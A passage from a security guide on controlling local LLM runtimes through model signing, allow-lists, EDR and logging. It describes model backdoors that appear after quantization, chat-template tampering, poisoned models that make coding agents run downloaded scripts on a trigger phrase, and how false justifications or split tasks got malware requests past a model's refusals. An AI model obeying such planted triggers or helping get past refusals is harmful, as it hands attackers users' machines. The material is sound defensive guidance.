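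There appears to be no recent count of how much is signed across Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. A signed commit identifies who made a change in Git, which is different from signing a finished model. Signing is probably still rare among the files that people run on laptops. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and describes them as circulating without signatures or records of origin.

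Ollama checks each file it downloads against a hash, but the registry supplies both the file and the hash. The check catches a damaged download, though it would not catch a bad model that someone had uploaded to the registry.

### Why a converted copy needs a new signature

Most GGUF files are quantized copies, with less precise weights than the original. Quantization changes nearly every byte, so the original publisher's signature can't match the copy. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore calls for a new signature after every quantization, fine-tuning or other change.

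A new signature shows who made the copy, but not whether that person converted the original faithfully. The obvious test is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none fully recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which this test requires.

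Processors can round the same calculation differently. For example, a compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changes the last digits of the result. During quantization, this can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and so change the stored bytes. Two people can therefore quantize the same model and get different files, even if neither has tampered with it.

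Liu and Tsai could often reproduce a file once they supplied the missing details. For a quantized copy of IBM's granite-4.2-3b, they reproduced 263 of the 363 blocks of weights from the information on the model's page. When they also copied the precision of each block from the published file, all 363 matched exactly. Across four Qwen models, they used the extra details to reproduce seven of eight files on an Intel-type processor and five of eight on an Arm processor.

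A copy that is nearly identical to the original model can still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, an attacker could make about two million small random changes that their statistical test could not distinguish from ordinary rounding differences. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. By slightly altering the numbers for one word, Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test did not detect the change.

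It is safest for the organization to convert models itself. An administrator verifies the signed original, converts it with one approved build of llama.cpp and signs the result. The administrator should also record the build and its compiler settings, the precision of each block and the hash of any calibration file, which guides the rounding. The organization has to keep the calibration file as well as its hash, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate a published one even from the same text. They also found that the compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off` removed most of the differences between processors and had almost no effect on the quality of the one model they tested.

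This is too much work for every experimental model on a workstation. It is reasonable for the handful of models on the shared servers.

### What a valid signature can't rule out

A valid signature on a model, like one on a program, identifies the signer and shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors. A publisher may unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and sign it in good faith. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, compares this with the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature.

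An attacker may also control the signer's account. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that when a software registry signs whatever people upload, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as one from the real publisher. A model site that signs during upload, as Kaggle's prototype does, has the same weakness.

Converting the model in-house doesn't solve this either. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and turn harmful only after quantization. Converting such a model without any tampering still produces the harmful version, and repeating the conversion produces it again.

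Scanners that can find code in a pickle file can't find a backdoor in the weights, and test questions can miss both a backdoor and an altered template. The organization therefore has to limit the damage an approved model could do, for example by requiring a person to approve a coding tool's commands and by keeping cloud credentials where the tool can't access them.

### Approving and distributing unsigned models

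Since most models have no signature, the organization needs a procedure that works without one. An administrator does the following on a separate machine that holds no credentials:

1. **Pin the revision.** On Hugging Face, the name "main" always refers to the newest version, while a 40-character commit ID refers to one fixed version. `hf download OWNER/MODEL --revision COMMIT --local-dir DIR` downloads that version.
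2. **Check the source.** The administrator confirms that the publisher's own website links to the account, since anyone can open an account with a similar name.
3. **Scan the files.** The administrator refuses pickles and Python code and compares the chat template with the original.
4. **Record the hashes.** Sigstore's *model transparency* describes a command, `model_signing digest DIR`, that computes one hash for the whole folder. If the installed version lacks it, `sha256sum` can hash each file.
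5. **Sign the approved folder.** The organization uses its own key, so every machine can check for the same signer.
6. **Copy it to the internal mirror.**

The recorded hash protects only against later changes, because it can't show whether the file was correct when the hash was recorded (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model after download and again just before loading it. At one gigabyte per second, reading a 40-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds, which is acceptable when a shared server starts but annoying on a laptop that loads models all day. An organization could check models at every start on its servers and once a day on other machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for verifying signed models on servers managed with Kubernetes, which runs groups of containers.

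Ollama needs a different check because it copies models into its own store, so the files on disk no longer match the signed folder. The hash in its model list covers both the weights and the template, so altering the template should change the hash even if the model's name stays the same. The administrator compares this hash with the one on a clean machine that pulled the model from the mirror.

Ollama's list won't reveal a file that someone has edited directly on the disk. Each file's name contains the hash it had when Ollama stored it, so on Linux this command, run in the `blobs` folder of Ollama's model store, prints the files that no longer match:

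`for f in sha256-*; do [ "sha256-$(sha256sum "$f" | cut -d' ' -f1)" = "$f" ] || echo "$f"; done`

An unfinished download will also appear in the output.

To test the whole procedure, the administrator makes four copies of an approved model folder. The first has a changed byte in the weights, the second has a changed chat template, the third has an extra file, and the fourth is intact but has a signature from a key the organization doesn't use. The check before loading should accept the original and reject all four copies. If it rejects only the copy with the changed weights, it is probably hashing only the weights.

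## Allow-lists for runtimes

An allow-list makes the operating system block any program the organization hasn't approved, regardless of who downloaded it or whether it has a valid signature. For example, if an employee downloads a genuine, signed copy of Jan, it won't start unless a rule covers it.

Application control is one of the Essential Eight, the Australian Signals Directorate's list of basic security measures. The directorate expects the control to cover libraries, scripts, installers and drivers as well as ordinary programs. It does not accept an app store, a web filter or a cloud reputation check as a substitute.

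### Rules by publisher, hash and folder

The agency accepts three kinds of rules. A publisher rule allows programs signed by a certain company. It should also specify the product, because otherwise it allows everything the company signs. A hash rule allows one exact file. A folder rule allows whatever is in a folder, so it is acceptable only if permissions stop users from changing the contents. Rules based on file names are not acceptable because anyone can rename a file.

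| Rule | The runtime updates | Someone reinstalls an old, vulnerable version | A user can write to the approved folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and product | New version starts | Old version starts | No effect |
| Publisher, product and minimum version | New version starts | Old version does not start | No effect |
| Hash | New version does not start until an administrator adds its hash | Old version starts if its hash is still on the list | No effect |
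| Folder | New version starts | Old version starts | Any program the user copies there starts, unless the tool checks permissions |

For a signed runtime, a publisher rule with a minimum version is the best choice. It needs little upkeep and blocks genuine but outdated copies supplied by an attacker. Hash rules are stricter but need an update with every release, and administrators tend to forget to remove old hashes. On Windows, they also can't paste in the hash that `Get-FileHash` prints. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, App Control for Business, the main Windows allow-listing tool, uses a different hash that leaves out the signature.

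Folder rules work poorly for Ollama on Windows because its installer puts the program in the user's own folder. App Control checks the permissions when a program starts and by default ignores a folder rule if ordinary users can write to that folder. AppLocker, the older Windows tool, doesn't check this, so the Australian sample rules for it allow programs to run from the Windows folder but exclude several places inside it, such as `C:\Windows\Temp`.

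### Tools for each operating system

Microsoft recommends App Control over AppLocker, which now gets only security fixes. AppLocker's rules for libraries are off by default, according to Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules*. However, AppLocker rules can apply to particular users or groups, which is an advantage on a machine that several people use.

A personal laptop without an administrator can use Windows 11's Smart App Control, which checks the signature of every program, library and script, and asks a Microsoft cloud service about unsigned files. Until April 2026, a user who turned it off could not turn it back on, according to text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft Defender product manager. Smart App Control accepts any trusted program, including runtimes an employer hasn't approved, so it doesn't replace an organization's own allow-list.

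On a Mac, Gatekeeper has a similar limit. It accepts apps from any developer with a valid Apple Developer ID, and administrators can override it for a single app, according to Stigaview's *The macOS system must apply gatekeeper settings to block applications*. macOS 27 adds a real allow-list that also covers command-line tools, according to Jamf's *WWDC26*. The AlwaysAllowManagedApps setting approves every app the organization's management tool has installed. The Mac blocks any program that is on both the allow-list and the deny-list.

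macOS 27 runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips, as Workbrew's *Beyond WWDC* points out. Intel Macs can use Santa, an open-source tool. In its Monitor mode, programs without a rule can run, and in Lockdown mode they can't. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, Santa's documentation, lists no rule type for version numbers, but a rule can require that the developer signed the program on or after a certain date. Santa's certificate rules ignore expiry and revocation, so if someone steals a runtime maker's signing key, the administrator has to block that certificate by hand.

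Red Hat Enterprise Linux and its relatives have fapolicyd, a service that by default trusts the files the package manager installed. Ollama's install script bypasses the package manager, so fapolicyd blocks Ollama until an administrator adds it:

`fapolicyd-cli --file add /usr/local/bin/ollama --trust-file ollama`

`fapolicyd-cli --update`

Ollama's libraries in `/usr/local/lib/ollama` also need allow-list entries. By default, fapolicyd doesn't check whether a trusted file has changed, according to Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*, so an entry for Ollama allows whatever file is at that path, much as a folder rule allows whatever is in the folder. Setting `integrity = sha256` in the configuration adds a hash check but slows fapolicyd somewhat. With that setting, each Ollama update needs a new entry.

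The Linux kernel can also use the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) to check a program against a signed hash stored alongside it. Someone has to sign every file first, which is realistic on a shared server with a small, stable set of programs but not on a developer's workstation.

### Python and other interpreters

When vLLM starts, the operating system detects an approved program, Python, reading files. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business* explains that only some interpreters check each script with App Control. PowerShell does this check and runs an unapproved script only with reduced abilities. Many Python engines don't, so a policy that allows one of them also allows every script that engine can read.

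This matters most on workstations with coding tools. A tool can write a Python script at the model's request and run it, and an allow-list that approves Python won't block the script.

IMA has the same gap. It checks a script that a user starts directly, as in `./script.py`, but not `python script.py`, imported modules or code typed at Python's prompt. Linux 6.14 added a way for interpreters to check with the kernel whether a file may run. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* recommends this for Python on servers, where a script can access any file its account can, but each interpreter has to implement the check. In *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a discussion on Python's forum, one reply said this was not currently under consideration for standard Python, partly because the project lacked the staff to promise complete protection. The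 reply suggested building a custom interpreter with Python's audit hooks, which can call the organization's own checking code, but few organizations will want to maintain one.

fapolicyd can do more than IMA here because it can also control which files a program opens, and its rules can select files by type. It can therefore stop Python from reading an untrusted script, though not from running code typed on the command line. The administrator has to mark vLLM's many package files as trusted after every update.

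The simplest measure for laptops is to leave Python off the list, since a chat application doesn't need a separate copy. On a shared server, only the vLLM account should be able to run the approved Python, and that account should not have permission to change the package folder. Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon* describes fapolicyd rules that allow a program for one user and deny it to everyone else. Workstations will still have the gap, so the coding tool must not have access to credentials.

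### Libraries, unsigned builds and containers

Runtimes load much of their code from libraries. llama.cpp, for example, can load a separate library for each kind of graphics card. If the allow-list checks only the main program, a malicious library in the same folder runs with all the runtime's permissions. App Control checks libraries too, as do fapolicyd's default rules. Microsoft also describes App Control rules that let only one named program load a certain plug-in, which would suit a library that only LM Studio needs.

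An unsigned llama.cpp build needs a hash rule for the program and each library. The organization approves one build a month, so it needs a new set of hash rules each month. It could instead sign each approved build with its own key and write a publisher rule for that key. The key must be RSA, because App Control's signer rules don't support elliptic-curve signatures, and it can be no longer than 4,096 bits. An in-house signature won't work for Smart App Control, which accepts only certificates that lead to a root in Microsoft's root certificate program.

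Containers are harder to control because each has its own view of the file system, which fapolicyd doesn't take into account. STIG Viewer (2026), which hosts the US military's configuration rules, warns that this can cause trouble when containers start or run. On a shared server that uses containers, the administrator should try fapolicyd on one machine first and control the containers separately, by allowing only approved image hashes and not letting ordinary users start containers. On Windows, App Control on the host doesn't check programs inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine, so anyone who can use Docker can run an unapproved runtime. This is a good reason to keep Docker off ordinary laptops.

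### From audit mode to enforcement

In audit mode, programs start as usual, and the tool logs those it would have blocked. Santa's Monitor mode and fapolicyd's permissive mode serve the same purpose. The 400-machine organization could introduce App Control in these steps:

1. **Build a clean reference machine** for each class, with every approved program, and create the first rules from it. Microsoft recommends starting from one of the example policies included in Windows.
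2. **Record in audit mode for at least 30 days**, so that the log includes a monthly update. App Control logs event 3076 for each file it would have blocked, according to CloudInfra's *Configure App Control for Business In Intune*.
3. **Review the log.** The administrator finds out who needs each program before approving it. Approving everything in the log would also approve any malware already on the machines.
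4. **Write the missing rules**, using publisher rules with a minimum version where possible, hash rules for unsigned files and folder rules last.
5. **Enforce the policy on a pilot group**, such as 20 laptops and one shared server, for two weeks. Blocked files now produce event 3077.
6. **Extend it one class at a time.** Each exception goes into its own supplemental policy with a named owner and an end date, and the management tool removes it on that date.

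The pilot is necessary because audit mode doesn't predict every problem. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* describes an extra check on some software components that applies only under enforcement and logs nothing when it fails. Even in audit mode, some script hosts block code or reduce its rights.

The rules also need regular checks after the rollout. The Essential Eight has three maturity levels, and the top two require organizations to validate the rules on workstations at least once a year, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control*. A runtime that updates every month needs more frequent checks, so the administrator should repeat the tests below with each new version.

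### A policy for one signed runtime

Suppose the organization has approved Ollama 0.40.17 for its Windows laptops and wants to block older versions and every other runtime. It can use App Control's FilePublisher rule, which combines the signer's name, the certificate authority's certificate, the file's original name and a minimum version.

The administrator installs 0.40.17 on the clean reference machine, checks the signature and reads the fields the rule depends on:

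`(Get-Item .\ollama.exe).VersionInfo | Format-List OriginalFilename, FileVersion`

If either field is empty, this kind of rule won't work for the file, and the policy needs a hash rule instead. The next command creates rules for everything in the folder, with hash rules for files that have no usable signature:

`New-CIPolicy -ScanPath C:\Ref\Ollama -Level FilePublisher -Fallback Hash -UserPEs -FilePath C:\Ref\Ollama.xml`

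In the resulting file, the rule for ollama.exe should have `MinimumFileVersion` set to 0.40.17.0. The administrator merges the rules into a copy of Microsoft's DefaultWindows example policy and adds rules for the organization's other programs, including Ollama's installer and any helper programs it unpacks. DefaultWindows allows every app from the Microsoft Store, so to block runtimes from the Store, the organization has to remove that permission and individually approve the Store apps it needs.

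The policy leaves the managed installer option off. This option automatically allows whatever the device-management tool installs, which saves work but would also let an old version of Ollama keep running if the tool had installed it. An organization that wants the option should add a deny rule for Ollama versions 0.0.0.0 to 0.40.16.65535, because App Control applies deny rules before all others. The rule should include both limits, because a deny rule with only a minimum blocks that version and everything older.

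After the audit period, the administrator enforces the policy on an isolated machine and tries these files:

| Test file | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ollama 0.40.17 | Starts |
| The next Ollama release | Starts |
| Ollama 0.40.17 under a different file name | Starts, because the rule reads the original name stored in the file |
| Ollama 0.17.0, a genuine version with the memory leak CVE-2026-7482 | Does not start |
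| Ollama 0.40.17 with one changed byte | Does not start |
| A harmless program with another company's valid signature | Does not start |
| An unsigned llama-server.exe, renamed ollama.exe and placed in Ollama's folder | Does not start |

Each blocked file should also produce event 3077. Without that event, the program may have failed for another reason, such as a missing library.

A legitimate new release of Ollama may fail the allow-list check. The rule will no longer match if Ollama switches to a different certificate authority, and the hashes of any unsigned libraries will have changed. The administrator therefore has to test each release and distribute any new rules before the update itself.

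The minimum allowed version should rise only after the patching deadline. Otherwise, Ollama won't start on laptops that are still waiting for the update. Once the minimum rises, a laptop that was switched off for a month can't start its old copy. The rule doesn't stop a copy that is already running, so a laptop running an old one needs a restart.

### Developers and the cost of the list

According to text/plain, Smart App Control works well for most consumers but causes too much friction for developers and businesses, which often use unsigned or uncommon code. A developer who can't work on a managed workstation may switch to a personal laptop, where the organization controls neither patches nor logs and may not know that its source code is there. Overall security could then get worse even as the reports on managed machines improve.

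Santa has the most direct solution for developers who compile their own programs. The administrator marks the last tool in the build process as a compiler, and Santa then allows programs created by that tool to run for six months, but only on that machine. Developers can stay in Lockdown mode without requesting approval for each build. However, Santa also allows a malicious program if an attacker or a coding tool compiles it on the same machine.

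App Control's folder rules are a poor substitute. Developers need to write to their build folder, so the administrator would have to turn off the permission check, which would let any program copied into the folder run. It is better to let developers compile and try programs in the isolated test area and have a build server sign the ones they use every day.

A fast approval process also helps. North Pole Security's *Approval Workflows* describes a paid companion to Santa that lets a blocked user request a program and, once the request is approved, adds a rule allowing it on that user's machines. Microsoft advises organizations planning App Control to involve the help desk early, because support requests will rise at first. An organization can also let only managed machines log in to its source-code accounts, though users will resent this if those machines are unusable.

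The public evidence on how much work allow-lists create for developers is mostly qualitative, so the organization should measure the effect during its pilot. Useful figures are the number of legitimate programs blocked per developer each week, how long approval takes, and the number of workstations that stop connecting to the management tool. The organization should delay enforcement while approvals regularly take more than a working day.

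The objection applies mainly to workstations, because shared servers run few programs and most laptop users rarely install new ones. An allow-list also protects workstations less, since developers can run almost anything through Python. The organization should therefore enforce the list on servers first, then on laptops, and on workstations only once the test area and the approval process work.

### Why approved models need another mechanism

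An allow-list for programs doesn't control which models a runtime loads, because the operating system treats model files as data. The Australian list of file types that application control should cover also omits model files. An approved copy of Ollama can therefore load an unapproved model without producing a blocked event.

fapolicyd comes closest to covering both because it can control which files a program opens. But with its hash check on, it would have to read each model in full, which would slow loading. A llamafile is an exception on any system, since one hash rule covers both the program and the model inside it.

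For all other models, the organization needs the internal mirror and hash checks before loading. On a shared server, the runtime's account should also have read-only access to the model folder, so only an administrator can add a model. A laptop user who owns the model folder can still copy in a file from a USB drive, and only a later comparison with the approved hashes will detect it.

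## EDR and logs

An allow-list controls which programs may start, but not what they do afterward. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved copy of Ollama, the attacker's commands run under the name of a trusted program. EDR can reveal this because it records which program started each command.

### What EDR can and can't see

An EDR product puts a sensor on each machine. The operating system notifies the sensor when a program starts, writes a file or opens a network connection, and the sensor sends these events to a central service that compares them with detection rules. If an attacker used a flaw in Ollama to run a command on a Linux server, the sensor would record that Ollama started a shell (a program that runs typed commands), that the shell started a download tool, that the tool connected to an outside address, and that a new file appeared among the scheduled jobs. Any of these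 events can be innocent alone, but Ollama would not normally cause all four.

An EDR sensor generally doesn't interpret prompts. It can record that a chat window connected to port 11434, but the record looks the same whether the user asked for a recipe or a password-stealing script. The sensor also generally can't inspect GPU memory, which the model uses for most of its computation, because the graphics driver manages that memory. Some products also omit loopback connections to save space, so an administrator should check whether a test request to a local model appears in the EDR console.

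Containers on Linux share the host's kernel, so a sensor on the host can usually see the programs running in them. On Windows and macOS, Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine, which hides their programs from the host's sensor.

The best public evidence on these limits is *Denying the Worm* (2026), in which the EDR vendor CrowdStrike describes its attempt to detect SANDWORM_MODE. This worm spread in February 2026 through 19 malicious packages for JavaScript developers and tampered with their AI coding tools. Of the 14 behaviors CrowdStrike investigated, only 9 could produce any signal, and only 2 were reliable enough to show customers as alerts. The worm's search for local AI services looked just like the health checks that ordinary development tools perform. The rules that worked combined a particular parent program with a target that few programs have reason to touch.

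The worm also waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines before running its main part. If the EDR service deletes its detailed records after two days, nobody can connect a password theft on Friday to the package someone installed on Monday. The organization should keep records of program starts and package installations for at least 30 days.

### Normal behavior for a runtime

A rule that detects unusual behavior needs a description of normal behavior. To get one, the administrator can run each approved runtime on a clean machine for a week, load every approved model and save the EDR record. The table shows roughly what to expect.

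| Activity | Normal | Worth an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | Ollama starts a separate process to run a model; vLLM starts Python workers and may run a compiler while loading | Ollama or llama-server starts a shell, PowerShell or a download tool |
| Writing files | Model folder, logs and, on laptops, the folder for updates | Startup folder, scheduled jobs, new services, login keys |
| Connecting out from a laptop | Ollama's update server and model registry | An unknown address, especially a bare IP address |
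| Connecting out from a shared server | The destinations its firewall rules allow | Anything else, even if the firewall blocks it |
| Using the GPU | Rises and falls with requests | Stays high for an hour when nobody is sending requests |

The alert for a model server starting a shell should come first. Ollama and llama-server rarely need to start one, so the rule should produce few false alarms. LM Studio can start helper programs that give a model access to files and other tools, so its rule should exclude the helpers that the organization has approved. For vLLM, the rule should exclude the compiler and the few commands that appear on the clean machine at startup.

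A recent mining campaign would set off several of these alerts. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis carried out and written by Anthropic's Claude, examines a Linux backdoor that protects other malware. Since mid-November, new versions have also acted as a fake model registry. When an Ollama server pulls the fake model, file names in the reply cause it to save a cryptocurrency-mining library outside the model folder. The backdoor installs a system service and scheduled jobs to survive restarts, and finds its control server by reading a short poem on the text-sharing site Pastebin. A mining botnet that used poems in a similar way infected more than 3,400 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*.

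A model server that writes a library outside its model folder or connects to Pastebin is behaving abnormally, so a defender can notice the problem without recognizing the poem. If Ollama loads the library, a list of programs using the GPU will show only Ollama, so the administrator has to compare GPU use with the number of requests. A GPU that is 95% busy at 3 a.m., with no requests in the log and no scheduled job, needs an explanation.

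EDR can also respond by stopping a program or cutting a machine off from the network. Automatic isolation is reasonable for a laptop, since a false alarm affects one person. On a shared server, it would stop a whole team's work, so the EDR should instead stop the suspicious child process and alert an administrator.

### Folder exclusions

Security software often scans a file when a program opens it. Scanning a large model can slow loading about as much as a hash check does, so administrators are tempted to exclude the model folder. Any malware in that folder then goes unscanned too.

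Attackers have already hidden malware in model files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows remote-access trojan after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that runtimes never read. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model's replies began with a command that unpacks and runs the trojan.

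The other three models target coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), they are designed to make an agent with shell access download and run a script whenever the user's message contains a certain common phrase. Although these are only five models among more than three million, and a download doesn't prove an infection, all five were advertised as "uncensored", a kind of model that employees may well look for on their own.

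Scanning the model folder gives only partial protection. The trojan in one of the two files was compressed, which hides it from simple pattern matching, and some scanners skip very large files. EDR has a better chance of catching the next step, when PowerShell opens a model file and a new program appears on the disk, so an exclusion must never turn off behavior monitoring.

Products differ in what an exclusion covers. In Microsoft Defender, a folder exclusion skips the files in that folder. A process exclusion skips every file that the named program opens, wherever it is, so excluding `ollama.exe` covers much more than the models. The organization should limit exclusions as follows:

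- Measure the delay first. If a model loads only two seconds faster without scanning, the exclusion isn't worth the risk.
- Scan every model on the machine where administrators approve it, before it reaches the mirror.
- On shared servers, exclude only the model folder, and only if ordinary users and the runtime's account can't write to it.
- On laptops, avoid exclusions, because any program running under the user's account can write to Ollama's model folder.
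- Never exclude a runtime's process, a download folder or a temporary folder.
- Give each exclusion an owner and an end date.

On Windows, an administrator can list the current exclusions in Microsoft Defender with this command:

`Get-MpPreference | Select-Object ExclusionPath, ExclusionProcess, ExclusionExtension`

An administrator can use the EICAR test file, a harmless text file that antivirus programs treat as malware, to test how far an exclusion reaches. A copy in the excluded folder should not trigger an alert, but a copy in the folder above it should. If neither copy triggers an alert, the exclusion is too broad or the scanner isn't working.

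### Malware that uses a local model

Malware can also use a model to write its commands. On August 26, 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (ESET, 2025). The program used Ollama to send fixed prompts to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, then ran the short scripts the model returned to list files, copy some of them out and encrypt data. ESET had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, but had seen no attacks.

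NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies PromptLock as a research prototype by NYU doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues, who wanted to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. On September 3, ESET updated its report to say PromptLock was a proof of concept.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, ESET's researchers pointed out that an attacker could avoid downloading a model of several gigabytes to the infected machine by tunneling requests to an Ollama server elsewhere. A search of the machine for unexpected model files would then find nothing, but EDR could still record the connection.

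There appears to be no confirmed attack since then in which malware ran its requests through a local model on the infected machine. Two cases come close:

- Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals developers' access tokens and has appeared in real attacks. It used AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. Such tools often send their requests to a cloud model, so this may not have involved local models.
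- SANDWORM_MODE contained code to rewrite itself with the victim's own copy of Ollama. The attackers had disabled this function in the samples that researchers saw, according to SC Media, and Sonatype's *SANDWORM_MODE* agrees that it did not run.

Malware that queries a remote model is better documented. Google reports that the Russian state group APT28 used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in June 2025. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (September 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. Cisco Talos analyzed CLOSEDQUORUM but has not confirmed its use in a real attack, according to Neely's *When command and control moves into model APIs* (2026).

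A remote model's provider can keep records of its use and cut off an attacker's access, but only the owner can do either for a local model. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, built a demonstration at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that looked for whatever model the victim had installed and asked it to write the missing parts of a malicious script. They suggest treating a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests as a security feature, and "uncensored" models as a risk. But refusals are weak protection. The model in their test refused an openly malicious request but complied when given a false justification, and splitting the work into small tasks also helped to avoid refusals.

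A laptop without a runtime may still have a model in its browser. *Living off the Local Model*, a paper from November 2026, examines the abuse of these small built-in models, which need no outside provider. The inventory of runtimes would miss them, so the administrator should also record which browsers include a model and turn the feature off where nobody needs it.

EDR rules should focus on which program is using the model. The inventory lists the programs that use each runtime, so a rule can report any other program that connects to port 11434 or 1234. This works best on laptops, where the list is short. On workstations, CrowdStrike's experience suggests the rule would raise too many false alarms, since coding tools often look for local models. There the organization should log the connection without raising an alert and use it as supporting evidence if the same program later opens hundreds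 of documents or writes to a startup folder.

### What runtimes log by default

EDR covers the runtime's behavior as a program, so the organization needs the runtime's own log to see the requests it handles. The default logs contain little that identifies who did what.

| | Ollama | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the log goes | A file on Windows and macOS, the system journal on Linux, the container's output in Docker | The terminal, or the service manager or container that runs it |
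| What it records for each request | Time, result code, duration, client address and path | Client address, path and result code |
| What is missing | User, model, model hash and prompt | User, model, model hash and prompt |
| How prompts can get in | Debug mode | Request logging, which the owner has to turn on; the details depend on the version |

Ollama's *Troubleshooting* lists where to find the server logs. On a Mac, they are in `~/.ollama/logs/server.log`. On Linux, `journalctl -u ollama` shows them, and for a container, `docker logs NAME` does. On Windows, the current log is `server.log` in `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Ollama`, and Ollama renames older ones `server-1.log`, `server-2.log` and so on, according to support.tools' *Ollama Server Logs*.

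A typical line in Ollama's log contains this information:

`2026/12/04 - 09:14:07 | 200 | 2.31s | 127.0.0.1 | POST "/api/chat"`

An investigator can tell that someone on the machine sent a chat request that succeeded. The line doesn't record which model answered, and on a shared server the address may be the proxy's. A line for `/api/create` would have the same gaps, so it would show that someone created a model but not the model's name.

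Splunk demonstrates that Ollama logs prompts when the owner sets `OLLAMA_DEBUG=1`. People often turn on debug mode to solve a problem and forget to turn it off. The log then stores every prompt in plain text, including any password pasted into a chat. The baseline should require debug mode to be off and give each exception an end date.

An intruder who takes over the runtime's account may be able to delete log files that the account owns, so each shared server should send its log lines to the collector within seconds.

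### Records from the proxy

On the shared servers, the proxy can add details that Ollama's logs leave out, since it has already checked the user's login. *ollama-proxy 0.1.0*, a small open-source example, can write a log file and require a separate key for creating, copying, deleting, pulling and pushing models. Its early version number is a reason to test it thoroughly before relying on it.

Whichever proxy the organization uses, each request should produce a record with these fields:

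| Field | Where the proxy gets it | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Time, in UTC | The server's clock, which the internal time server sets | The order of events on several machines |
| User or program | The checked session or token | Whose account was involved |
| Source address | The network connection | A stolen token in use on another machine |
| Operation | The path, such as `/api/chat` | Attempts to manage models |
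| Model name | The body of the request | Requests for an unapproved model |
| Model hash | A copy of Ollama's model list that the proxy refreshes every minute | An altered model under a familiar name |
| Result | The reply code, including refusals | Whether an attempt succeeded |
| Size | Bytes received and sent | Bulk copying or unusually long prompts |

The proxy must take the user's name from the login and discard any name the sender puts in a header. Otherwise, an intruder could make requests under a colleague's name. The proxy must also log the requests it refuses, which are often the first sign of a stolen account. Giving each request a random number helps match its log entry to the proxy's error messages.

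Administrators manage models from the server's command line, which doesn't go through the proxy, so the collector needs Ollama's own log and the server's login records to cover their work. If Ollama's log shows a successful create request at 02:10 and no administrator was logged in, someone has reached Ollama by another route.

Most laptops have no proxy and don't need one, since only one person uses the model. EDR events and Ollama's default log are enough for these laptops.

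### Four alert rules

The requests that Elzer and colleagues recorded on their decoys translate well into rules, because staff have little reason to send them.

| Alert | Condition | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Model change by a non-administrator | A create, copy, push, pull or delete request from an account outside the administrators' group, or a successful one with no administrator logged in | Ask the user; if they can't explain it, end the session and revoke the token |
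| Pull from an unapproved address | A model name that contains a server other than the internal mirror, a request that allows insecure connections, or a blocked outbound connection by the runtime | Disconnect the server if the download succeeded |
| Path or web address as a model name | A model name that contains `..`, `://` or the address of a cloud credential service | Treat the sender's machine as compromised |
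| Changed model | A model on the server whose name or hash is not on the approved list | Stop using the model and save a copy as evidence |

The third rule would have caught the file paths in the decoys' download requests. Another 27 download requests contained web addresses, 10 of which pointed to internal services. The third rule could miss an address written without `://`, but the second rule covers that case.

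The fourth rule is necessary because the request itself may leave no useful record. Altering a template, as in the NemoClaw attack, changes the model's hash but not its name. A script on each server can check the model list against the approved hashes every 10 minutes.

The first rule will sometimes catch an honest mistake. For example, a new employee may press the model download button in a chat program. The proxy refuses the request, so review of a single attempt can wait until the next working day. Five attempts in an hour, or one attempt by an automated job, deserve prompt review.

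One source sent the decoys a series of 19 requests, including downloads from internal addresses, altered templates and file paths. Such a series would set off several rules at once, and the alert system should group the alerts into one case so that the administrator doesn't receive a separate message for each request.

Elzer and colleagues have published their data, so an administrator can test the rules on real attack requests before using them. The decoys had no legitimate users, so the data can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the rules will cause. To measure false alarms, the organization can run the rules silently on its own servers for two weeks, as CrowdStrike does with new detections that aren't yet reliable enough for customers.

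### Whether to record full prompts

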